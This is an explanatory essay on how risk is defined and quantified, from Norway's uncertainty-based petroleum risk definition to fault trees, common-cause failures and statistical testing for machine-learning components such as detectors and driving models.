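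Jan-Erik Vinnem, the risk researcher who had criticized the assessment of the gas plant near Stavanger, objects to this reuse in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (2025). He argues that it conflicts with the Norwegian requirement for continuous improvement, since a design that only has to match earlier ones need not be any safer. Samdal expects reuse to make designs safer, because engineers who get advice in time can choose a more robust design. Neither gives data comparing platforms designed with and without such reuse.

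It is also unclear how much of this was due to the new definition. Samdal's talk describes RISP as triggered by it, but companies had good reason to want faster and cheaper analyses anyway. The 2024 edition of the standard doesn't require such analyses, so a company can accept the new definition and still calculate its risks in full. Sandøy jokingly divides the standard's users into "RISP-ians" and "probabilists", and it allows both to carry on.

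### What people in the industry noticed

Standal and colleagues interviewed 12 risk professionals from four petroleum companies, most of whom had at least 20 years of experience. The participants disagreed about what the definition meant. Some thought that probability and consequences already covered uncertainty, for example through confidence intervals, and one called the focus on uncertainty an "academic issue that doesn't concern me". Others treated uncertainty as a third factor, and one company had kept its risk matrix and added a rating for how sure the analysts were. Still others saw uncertainty as fundamental because it affects every assumption, model and piece of data in an analysis. Most participants leaned toward treating uncertainty as a separate and important part of risk.

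Most of them reported only small changes in method. The main one was that analyses now described their assumptions more fully in words, often to supplement the numbers. One risk manager said of the assumptions that "you used to have to search through the document to find them", but wasn't sure whether this had changed because of the new definition or because the field had matured.

Analysts noticed a bigger change in what they could tell decision-makers. They had already known about many of the uncertainties, but the regulator's definition gave them a reason to report them. They could also cite the definition when they discussed uncertainty, which made them less likely to seem vague or indecisive. This supports part of Aven's argument that definitions matter.

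Two other interview studies found somewhat more change. *Redefinition of Risk in Norwegian Petroleum* (2023) is based on interviews with seven operational decision-makers, the kind of people the analysts report to. It found greater awareness of uncertainty and the adoption of new tools and assessments, but also a need for better ones. Haavik, Kongsvik and Vigen (2023), in *Risk in transit*, interviewed oil company employees and consultants, and likewise found greater awareness and some direct effects on analysis tools. But they also found that companies could adapt the definition to their own needs, and that the regulator had more difficulty auditing them in a structured way because the companies understood uncertainty differently.

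The studies may disagree less than they seem to, since an extra rating in a matrix could count as either a new tool or a small change. All three are small or rely on what people remember and choose to report. Standal and colleagues recruited participants through company contacts, who forwarded the invitations, so they don't know how many people declined or whether those people had different views. The participants also knew that the interviews were about the new definition, which may have led them to give it more credit. The interviews took place before the 2024 edition of Z-013 came out, so they can't show its effects, which Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues leave to a future study.

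### Accidents before and after 2015

None of these studies measured an effect on accidents, though Norway has good data. Since 2001 the regulator has published annual counts of events that could have led to a major accident, such as gas leaks and ships on a collision course. Vinnem reports about 100 of these events a year just after 2000. The number fell to just under 40 by 2013 and stayed near that level for almost ten years before dropping to 26 in 2023. Larger oil and gas leaks followed the same pattern. They fell from about 40 a year to six in 2012, then stayed between five and ten a year until 2023, when there were four.

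Most of the improvement therefore came before the new definition. This doesn't show that the definition failed, because other things changed at about the same time. Oil prices collapsed around 2014, and suppliers had to accept worse contracts. This was expected to increase the risk of accidents, according to a study for the regulator. The definition might have prevented such an increase, or had no effect. The regulator and the industry also started several other safety initiatives in these years, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the definition.

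### AI on oil installations

Lootz and colleagues think the definition is especially useful for artificial intelligence, which Norwegian companies already use to detect corrosion, plan maintenance and help drill wells. They report that many of the models are wrong in 10% to 30% of cases during testing. Most of these systems advise people rather than act by themselves, and developers often assume that a person will notice any mistake. Lootz and colleagues doubt this, because research shows that people are poor at monitoring automated systems for long periods.

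The regulator has received no reports of AI incidents in the industry. But the industry has no criteria for reporting them, and Lootz and colleagues have seen no company report them systematically. They treat the missing reports as a lack of knowledge, which calls for caution. A careful analyst could reach the same conclusion with a probability-based definition, because a lack of reports is not evidence of safety when companies don't report incidents systematically.

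They also report that talking about uncertainty has helped them start useful conversations with developers who are new to the industry. This is the regulator's opinion of its own definition, but they acknowledge that ten years after the change, they still sometimes see companies focus narrowly on probabilities and consequences. In some AI projects, companies have not even properly considered how a wrong prediction could injure someone or contribute to a major accident.

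## How does a component's error rate become a risk of harm?

The word "risk" means different things in statistical learning and safety engineering. In statistical learning, risk is the average loss over all the cases a model may be given, where the loss is a number that scores how wrong an answer is. This average does not count injuries, so a model with a very low risk in this sense can still be dangerous. To work out the risk of harm, an analyst also has to know what happens after the model gives a wrong answer.

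### Risk as average loss

Let h be the model, X an input such as a camera image, and Y the correct answer. If L is the loss, the risk is its expected value:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because nobody knows how likely each possible image is. Engineers instead average the loss over the m examples they have, and call the result the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × (sum over examples i = 1 to m of L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ))

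Training usually means searching for a model with a low empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss over a set of test cases is the error rate. The detector on the factory's driverless trucks missed 10 people in 10,000 staged encounters, an error rate of 0.1%.

Varshney (2016) argued in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that minimizing average loss is not enough to make a system safe. Varshney defined safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Average loss does not account for epistemic uncertainty, and it usually does not account for harm either.

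The usual loss function depends only on the model's answer and the correct one, so it counts every miss equally, as an error rate does. A loss that measured harm to people would also have to depend on the input x, because the input shows the situation.

The training examples may also come from a different mix of situations than the model will be used in. Even if the mix is right, the rarest situations may be missing. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a person lying on the floor. The 10,000 staged encounters would probably include none, and missing every such person would add only 0.001 percentage points to the detector's long-run error rate. For situations unlike any in the training examples, the model's outputs depend on assumptions built into the learning method.

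A component's long-run error rate can also differ greatly from its error rate over a few uses. If a hospital uses a diagnostic model with a 0.1% error rate on ten patients and the model is wrong about one of them, the error rate for those patients is 10%.

Varshney thought that average loss was a sufficient guide when a system makes huge numbers of low-stakes decisions, such as which news story to put at the top of a web page. For medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences, Varshney recommended borrowing methods from safety engineering. One of these works like a safety margin. Engineers list the conditions they are unsure about, compare each model with the best one available under each condition, and choose the model with the smallest worst shortfall. Here is an invented example with two detectors:

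| | Lamps working | Lamps out |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of detector A | 0.1% | 2% |
| Miss rate of detector B | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If the lamps work 95% of the time, the average miss rate is 0.195% for A and 0.31% for B, so A has the lower average loss. But A's worst shortfall is 1.5 percentage points, when the lamps are out, while B's is only 0.2 points, when they are working. The cautious rule therefore selects B. This rule doesn't require a probability of lamp failure, but someone must still identify lamp failure as a possibility.

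Later the same year, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extended the argument to machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, which have so many possible outcomes that nobody could list them all, let alone quantify the harm from each. The paper also qualified another of the borrowed methods, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low and a person decides instead. This works only if the person has time, so a machine that must react in milliseconds needs an automatic way to stop.

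Much of this criticism concerns how engineers usually choose the loss and the examples, not the formula itself. If the loss measured injuries and the examples matched the factory, the average loss would be the expected number of injuries per encounter. The engineers would still have to find out how often a missed person gets hurt, which depends on much more than the detector.

### From a missed person to an injury

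In the factory, the chain from a wrong output to harm might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The detector misses a person | A backup scanner detects the person |
| Failure of the safeguards | Neither device triggers the brakes | The truck was about to turn or stop anyway |
| Hazardous event | The truck drives at the person | The person steps aside |
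| Harm | The truck injures the person | |

Some wrong outputs do not lead to harm. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* gives the example of a system that classifies traffic lights. If it mistakes a red light for green, somebody could die, but if it mistakes a green light for red, the main result is a delay. An error rate that counts both errors together is a poor basis for estimating harm.

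The same study traces how a component's error can lead to harm in a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The researchers used a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. For each flow of data between two components, analysts ask what would happen if it deviated in some standard way, such as "too late" or "wrong value". When the object detector passes a wrong value to the path planner, the vehicle may steer erratically, get too close to the equipment and hit it. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance and a rule that the vehicle stays as far away as it can when its detections are uncertain.

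The researchers then turned these chains into a fault tree, with the loss of a safe distance at the top and misclassification as one of the basic events at the bottom. If an event requires several failures together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, taking the probability of each failure given those already counted. If any one of several rare failures is enough to cause the event, the analyst can add their probabilities.

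For the factory, suppose that the fleet meets people 1,000,000 times a year. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the detector misses 1,000 of them. A backup scanner that misses 1% of those people leaves 10 whom neither device has detected. If 10% of these encounters end in an injury, the trucks injure one person a year on average:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

### When the backup fails in the same cases

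The 1% in this calculation has to be the scanner's miss rate for people the detector has already missed, which may be very different from its miss rate for people in general. If both devices fail in the dark, the scanner might miss 20% of the people the detector misses. That leaves 200 undetected people and 20 injuries a year, even with no change to the detector.

Separate tests of the two devices would not reveal the problem. Suppose that both work perfectly in good light, and that 50,000 of the encounters happen in the dark:

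| | Encounters | Detector misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the light | 950,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the dark | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (1%) | 200 |

The detector's overall miss rate is still 0.1% and the scanner's 1%. An engineer who multiplied these rates would expect 10 people a year to be missed by both devices. But the darkness is a common cause of failure, like the flood that stops both of a reactor's emergency pumps.

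The engineers could test the scanner on the ten people the detector missed in the staged encounters, but ten cases are too few. Even if the scanner misses 20% of such people, it has an 11% chance of detecting all ten.

Darkness can also affect the last factor in the calculation, the share of these encounters that end in an injury. A worker in an unlit aisle is less likely to see the truck coming, so that share might be 30% instead of 10%. The trucks would then injure 60 people a year.

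Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, discuss existing standards for electronic safety systems, which require such a backup to be sufficiently independent of the learned component. Engineers must find and remove causes that could disable both, and ways the failure of one could make the other fail. If they succeed, the backup has to meet the strict safety requirements, but the learned component does not.

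Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more learned components side by side. Each should use a different kind of input, or a different model trained by a separate team on different data. In the factory, a different input would help most, because two camera systems from different teams can both fail in an unlit aisle, whereas a pressure-sensitive bumper works in the dark.

### Working backward to a limit for the detector

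A fault tree can also start from a target for the whole system and show what each component must achieve. Suppose the factory will tolerate at most three injuries a year. It reserves one of them for brake faults, computer breakdowns and other causes, which leaves two for people whom the detector misses. The highest miss rate the detector may have is then

2 / (1,000,000 × b × 0.1)

where b is the share of the detector's misses that the backup also misses.

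| Share that the backup also misses (b) | Highest miss rate allowed for the detector |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 0.01% |

If the backup is independent, this gives the 0.2% limit that the factory used to compare two detectors. If both devices fail in the dark, the limit is twenty times stricter, and a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% no longer meets it. The factory could then use the tree to compare the effects of retraining the detector, replacing the scanner or repairing the lamps.

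Retraining the detector could reduce the risk by less than expected, because it may eliminate the easier misses, such as those in good light, and leave the ones that the scanner also misses. The value of b would then rise as the detector's error rate fell, so the engineers would have to measure it again.

The researchers describe this kind of allocation for the underwater vehicle. They don't set a numerical target, so their case study shows how to structure the calculation but not what error rate the vehicle's classifier would need. They suggest using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that data on it may be lacking.

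The engineers also have to decide which error rate to put into the tree. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using an upper bound instead of the measured rate. Learning theory gives bounds of this form, which hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

Here H is the set of models that the training could have produced, D is the training data, and f is a margin that depends partly on how complex the models are. A bound would be safer than a measured rate, which can be too low by chance. But for deep neural networks, the bounds available in 2020 differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude. If a bound put the error rate of the factory's detector at 10% instead of 0.1%, the calculation would give 100 injuries a year instead of one, and even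 an excellent detector would fail the assessment.

Such bounds also assume that the training examples have the same distribution as the cases encountered in use. Kaindl and Kramer recommend adding difficult cases to the training data when the bound is too high, but they acknowledge that doing so may invalidate this assumption.

### Per encounter, per worker or per year

People who agree on the number of injuries can still state very different probabilities of harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a probability means little until somebody specifies the event.

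They compare this to a weather forecast with a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that rain falls at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. In the second case, some rain that day is almost certain.

If the factory has 500 workers who share the encounters equally, the two versions of the fleet calculation give these probabilities:

| Event | Independent backup (1 injury a year) | Both devices fail in the dark (20 injuries a year) |
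|---|---|---|
| A given encounter ends in an injury | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| A given worker suffers an injury within a year | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 25 |
| At least one worker suffers an injury within a year | 63% | Almost 100% |

All the figures in a column are correct and describe the same trucks, but comparing the probability per encounter with a limit per year would be meaningless. The average per worker can also mislead, because it hides differences between workers. If 50 night-shift workers have all the encounters in the dark, all 20 injuries happen to them, and each has about a one in three chance of injury every year.

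Under the AI Act, companies assess some of these risks themselves, and a lower risk can mean fewer obligations. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation suits it. For example, a company that gives a probability of zero to any harm it has never observed would have a reason to collect less data. A careful statistician would at least report an upper limit on that probability. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make such selection easier to spot.

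Their argument also casts doubt on whether some applications are too harmless to worry about. Ranking news stories was one of Varshney's low-stakes examples. Gasiola and colleagues consider social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effects of thousands of posts can add up. The probability of harm from a single post would not reflect this cumulative harm.

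On one reading, the Act implicitly puts severity first. A regulator would ask how bad the harm could be before considering its probability, partly because an expected value can make a rare but extreme harm look minor. A developer who wanted to work this way would need to know both how many errors a system makes and how severe they are.

### Similar average errors, different severity

For example, in *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an automated-driving model that takes camera images and produces a planned path for the car and a written explanation, such as "slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking". They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, once with each of eight kinds of image disturbance, including noise, fog and extra brightness, for a total of 15,968 disturbed runs.

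For each run, the shift in the planned path was measured against the path the model had produced with clean images. This figure combines the shifts at 64 points along the path, so a value of 20 meters doesn't mean that the car would end up 20 meters off the road. The explanation also changed in 34% of the runs. The average shift was 21.8 meters in those runs and about 4.1 meters in the others.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj divided the runs with changed explanations into six bands of severity. Two of the disturbances had similar average shifts but differed in how often the shift was severe:

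| Disturbance | Average shift | Share of runs in the two most severe bands |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 23.3 m | 7.5% |
| Extra brightness | 21.0 m | 4.9% |

The average is 11% higher for heavy noise, but the share of severe shifts is 53% higher. An engineer who compared only the averages would treat the two conditions as almost equally bad.

The driving situation mattered even more. When the explanation changed, 11.8% of the shifts at stop signals were severe, compared with 2.9% when the car was keeping its lane. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that disturbed images make a car drift slightly when it is keeping its lane, but can change its decision from stopping to going at a stop signal.

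These percentages leave out the runs in which the explanation stayed the same. The counts in the study make it possible to include them in the total:

| Situation | Runs in which the explanation changed | Severe shifts among those runs | The same severe shifts as a share of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Keeping lane | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

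Disturbances changed the explanation more often at intersections than at stop signals, so intersections are slightly worse by this measure. The ranking depends on which event is chosen, just as the factory's probabilities do, but lane keeping is the mildest of the three on either measure.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the size of the shift as a stand-in for harm, but a severe shift is not necessarily a crash, and they had no data on collisions or near misses. They tested only one model on one set of clips, and both researchers work for NVIDIA, which developed the model. The study shows that an average can hide differences in severity, but not which disturbance would injure more people.

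### Models without a fixed task

The factory's engineers can draw their chain because the detector has one job in one kind of place. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, might write software in the morning and answer a medical question in the afternoon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, go through the usual steps of risk management and find unsolved problems at each one. Several of them affect the chain from error to harm:

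- **The task.** Analysts normally start from a system's intended use. A general-purpose model has many uses, and other companies adapt it or connect it to tools, so it's unclear where the system ends and who should analyze which part.
- **The scenarios.** There are few past accidents to learn from. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, which may reflect what attracted publicity more than what was likely or severe.
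- **The safeguards.** Many are new and have no track record, so there is little basis for a figure like the scanner's 1%.

There is also no stable population of demands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. An attacker whose first 100 messages fail will use what they have learned to write the next one, so the detector's error rate on those 100 probably underestimates the chance that a later message gets through.

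A low error rate can even increase the risk. Touzet and colleagues report a distinction between hazards that arise from a model's incompetence and those from its competence. If a criminal asks for a program that breaks into computers, the harm comes from a correct answer. A model that makes fewer mistakes on a test of hacking skills may therefore be more dangerous, whereas fewer mistakes on its test never make the factory's detector more dangerous.

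AI developers mostly measure what their models can do, and many have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores are "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". They want developers to build scenarios that lead step by step from a source of danger to a harm, and to estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario.

Ziosi and colleagues sketch such a scenario for ransomware, which is software that locks a company's files until it pays. Criminals use a model to collect email addresses, write the software and compose convincing messages. This saves them time and expertise, so they can make more attempts and succeed more often. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

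| | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| With the model | 3,000 | 4% | 120 |

The table doesn't include the model's score on a hacking test, so somebody has to translate that score into the 3,000 and the 4%. Touzet and colleagues describe one attempt, in which researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a given step of an attack. This method connects test results to harm through expert judgment, which may be based on weak knowledge.

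The steps can also depend on each other, like the factory's two devices. A company that has neglected its email filters may also have neglected its backups, so an attack that gets past the filters is more likely to succeed at the next step. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They recommend methods that represent these dependencies explicitly, such as Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others.

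Researchers have built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks, according to Ziosi and colleagues. But a single type of risk may consist of many scenarios that affect one another, and there is no agreed way to summarize them in one figure.

The problem is smaller for a company that uses a general-purpose model for one task. A hospital that uses the model to summarize discharge letters can count the letters, check a sample for wrong doses, and find out how often a pharmacist catches them. A developer that offers the same model to everyone can't do this for every use.

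### Risk as expected harm

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from a single formula for any AI system. They define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm:

R = sum over all outcomes ω of L(ω) × p(ω)

This definition resembles the average loss in statistical learning, but ω is an event in the world, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the harm it causes. The definition addresses Varshney's criticism of loss functions that ignore harm to people. It also makes risk depend on where and how people use a system, so the same detector can have different risks in two factories.

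However, Banerjee and Raju state that their method does not directly observe R, L or p. It monitors how a system interacts with its surroundings and infers hidden risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and model. The total risk is then approximately the sum of three parts:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

To interpret the ratings, somebody still has to decide how to measure harm in the setting concerned and how much of it is acceptable.

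The sum also describes the factory poorly, because the 19 extra injuries a year come from the detector, the scanner and the unlit aisles together. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that components interact and that a fuller version could include the setting. In the three-component version, a convention determines which component gets the blame. A fault tree would show the darkness as a cause of both failures, so the owner would know to repair the lamps.

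In principle, the formula covers every possible outcome of using a general-purpose model, including the ransomware attacks. To apply it, an analyst would still need to estimate how many attacks criminals would attempt with the model's help, how many would succeed, and how much damage each would do.

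## How much testing shows that a failure rate is low enough?

If the backup scanner on the factory's driverless trucks fails in the same dark aisles as the detector, the detector must miss no more than one person in 10,000, a tenth of its measured rate. If the engineers retrain the detector and the new version hasn't missed anyone yet, they need to know how many encounters it must pass before the owner can rely on it.

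### Three divided by the limit

Let p be the limit, here 0.0001. If the detector's true miss rate is exactly p and the encounters are independent, its chance of passing n of them without a miss is (1 − p)^n. A worse detector has a smaller chance. The engineers want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a detector that exceeds the limit would rarely pass:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so

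n ≈ 3/p

The engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 if it passes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If they stage 100 encounters a day, the test will take 300 days.

A detector that misses only 1 person in 100,000 still has a 26% chance of failing this test by missing at least one person in 30,000 encounters. The engineers could plan a test that allows one miss, but it would need about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim. A test that allows two would need about 63,000.

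For much lower limits, testing alone is impractical. Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

Two papers from 1993 drew attention to this problem for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote one, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London wrote the other. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, summarize the main conclusion: some systems need such high reliability that failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time to demonstrate it. (Strigini is also one of the authors of the 2020 study.)

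In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did similar calculations for self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

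Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. With fewer miles, a 20% difference could too easily be due to chance.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

These calculations use only the test results. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as simulations and experience with similar systems, and they can include it by using Bayes' theorem. But they first have to state a complete prior, like the uniform one behind the original detector's Beta distribution. After a test with no failures, the result depends heavily on that prior, as with the reactors' clean record, and the engineers may have no good reason to choose one prior over another.

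Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only a confidence θ (theta) that the failure rate is at most ε (epsilon), a goal stricter than the limit p. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Suppose the factory's engineers are 90% confident that the new detector misses at most 1 person in 100,000, so θ is 0.9 and ε is p/10. The least favorable prior then has two parts:

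- It puts the 90% at exactly ε. Of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean test least likely, so it gets the least support from one.
- It puts the other 10% just above p. Of all the rates that exceed the limit, this one makes a clean test most likely, so a clean test does the least to rule it out.

After n encounters without a miss, Bayes' theorem gives the engineers' confidence that the rate is within the limit:

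θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the detector is good enough, and each encounter without a failure multiplies those odds by about 1.00009. For 95% confidence they need odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 such encounters.

This is far fewer than 30,000, but the engineers assumed most of the 95% at the start. The test only reduced their doubt from 10% to 5%. Without the prior, 8,300 clean encounters would support the same claim with only 56% confidence. The required number also depends strongly on the starting confidence:

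| Starting confidence that the detector meets the goal | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

The method also cannot support a claim that the miss rate is below ε, however many encounters pass without a miss, because the least favorable prior assigns no probability to rates below ε.

### Two kinds of 95%

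The 95% from the 30,000 encounters and the 95% from the 8,300 mean different things. The first describes the test, which a detector that exceeds the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. The second describes this particular detector, which has at least a 95% probability of being within the limit, given the test result and what the engineers believed beforehand.

Suppose vendors submit 100 detectors for the 30,000-encounter test. Each is either good, with a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, or bad, with a miss rate just above 1 in 10,000.

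| | If 90 of the 100 are good | If 10 of the 100 are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good detectors that pass, on average | 67 | 7.4 |
| Bad detectors that pass, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of passing detectors that are good | 99% | 62% |

The test has the same 95% confidence in both columns, since a bad detector passes 5% of the time in each. But a detector that passed is much more likely to be bad in the second column. To work out how likely it is to be good, its owner needs an estimate of what fraction of detectors were good before the test.

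### Background knowledge as a number

In Aven's terms, this starting estimate is background knowledge expressed as a number. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults. For driverless cars, they place their hopes mainly in simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional methods.

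Aven's objection to probabilities also applies to θ. The formula gives 8,300 encounters whether the engineers are 90% confident because 45 of the vendor's last 50 detectors met the same goal in service or because the vendor's salesperson persuaded them.

The engineers can at least check how much their starting confidence affects the result. If they should have started at 80% instead of 90%, 8,300 clean encounters leave them with 89% confidence. If they should have started at 50%, they have 68%. Flage and Aven recommend this kind of sensitivity test, and here it shows that the claim of 95% requires strong knowledge to support the 90%.

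A Bayesian could point out that the method already allows for weak knowledge, because it doesn't require a complete prior. The resulting 95% is the lower end of an interval probability. However, the interval covers only the engineers' ignorance about the shape of the prior, and the method treats the 90% as given.

When a failure rate is very low, assessors rarely see enough failures to make the prior unimportant, so including the background knowledge in a risk description matters most in these cases.

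### Road tests with and without a death

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question. They assumed that a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and asked how many miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the company has met its goal needs 69 million miles, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million, more than RAND's 275 million.

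The advantage of a strong prior disappears if somebody dies. Suppose the company wants to claim a rate of at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the human rate. The figures for one death below come from the study, and those for no deaths follow from the same formulas:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed with a uniform prior | Miles needed with conservative inference, starting at 90% |
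|---|---|---|
| 0 | 727 million | 186 million |
| 1 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |

With conservative inference, one death multiplies the required distance by about 21, because it changes the least favorable prior. The researchers assume that even a perfect computer can't get the death rate below one per 10^15 miles, since tires and engines can fail. After a death, the least favorable prior puts the 90% probability that the car meets its goal at this floor. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior the death is very strong evidence that the car hasn't met its goal.

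The result therefore depends on the floor, which hardly mattered before. If the floor were one death in 10^12 miles, the formula would require about 2.2 billion miles instead of 3.88 billion. Nobody has good data on which floor is right. The researchers defend the longer distances on grounds of public safety, since other priors may contain unintended optimistic assumptions.

If the company attributes the death to chance and keeps testing the car unchanged, it needs the extra miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if the company redesigns the car, the earlier data may no longer apply.

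### When the tests resemble each other

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. If the factory's engineers staged 30,000 encounters with the same colleague crossing the same well-lit aisle, they would learn little after the first few.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative inference to assessors who are unsure whether their tests are independent. The model has two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a test fails given that the previous one failed. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster and the tests are positively correlated. In the extreme case, the tests either all pass or all fail.

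In this extreme case, a system that fails with a probability of 1 in 10 has a 90% chance of a clean record, however long the test. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 tests has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 in a row. Every further 100,000 clean tests therefore make the first system about 2.7 times as plausible, relative to the second. An assessor who started with any belief in positive correlation will become more confident in the system at first and then less confident, even though no test has failed.

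Even a tiny doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of their examples, a system whose developers were aiming for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. An assessor who began with a 0.35% belief that the tests are positively correlated can only say that it is below 1 in 10, a bound about 2,000 times higher.

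A few failures can help. If a system fails two tests and passes the others, the tests can't be ones that all pass or all fail together. After enough further successes, the assessor's confidence can then approach certainty, although this can take an enormous number of tests. Passing every test also never undermines confidence in a system that might have no faults at all. That is possible for simple software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but nobody expects a learned detector to be free of faults.

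These results show that more of the same testing may not establish whether the failure rate is low enough. They assume the worst case that the assessor hasn't excluded, so they don't show that a long clean record is usually a sign of a problem. Salako and Zhao mention two pessimistic explanations for a clean record: the tests were too easy, or the test equipment failed to detect the failures. The factory's engineers could address the first by staging encounters in the dark and with people crouching, and the second by covering the camera on purpose and checking that the log records a miss.

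In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) assess doubts about assumptions separately from statistical uncertainty, then combine the two. For example, if engineers are 90% sure that their assumptions hold, and would have 95% confidence in the limit if they do, they can count on only about 86% confidence overall (0.90 × 0.95). Researchers are still studying how best to combine such doubts.

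### Testing the sensors separately

Developers can also avoid very long tests by measuring parts of the system and calculating how the whole will perform. BMW did this for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers per hour while the driver looks away. Werling, Faller and colleagues describe the method behind its development and regulatory approval in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025). They call it the "Approval Trap" when a company instead builds the car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving.

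Their framework starts with a list of hazardous situations and a design with redundant parts. Engineers then collect data on each part and on the traffic, simulate the situations many times to estimate the remaining risk, and check which uncertainties affect the result most.

A simplified example in the paper shows how this saves data. A car has a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. With a uniform prior for each, as for the factory's original detector, the probabilities of a miss at the next encounter are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

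P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, the engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The calculation reduces the amount of testing needed by a factor of 100.

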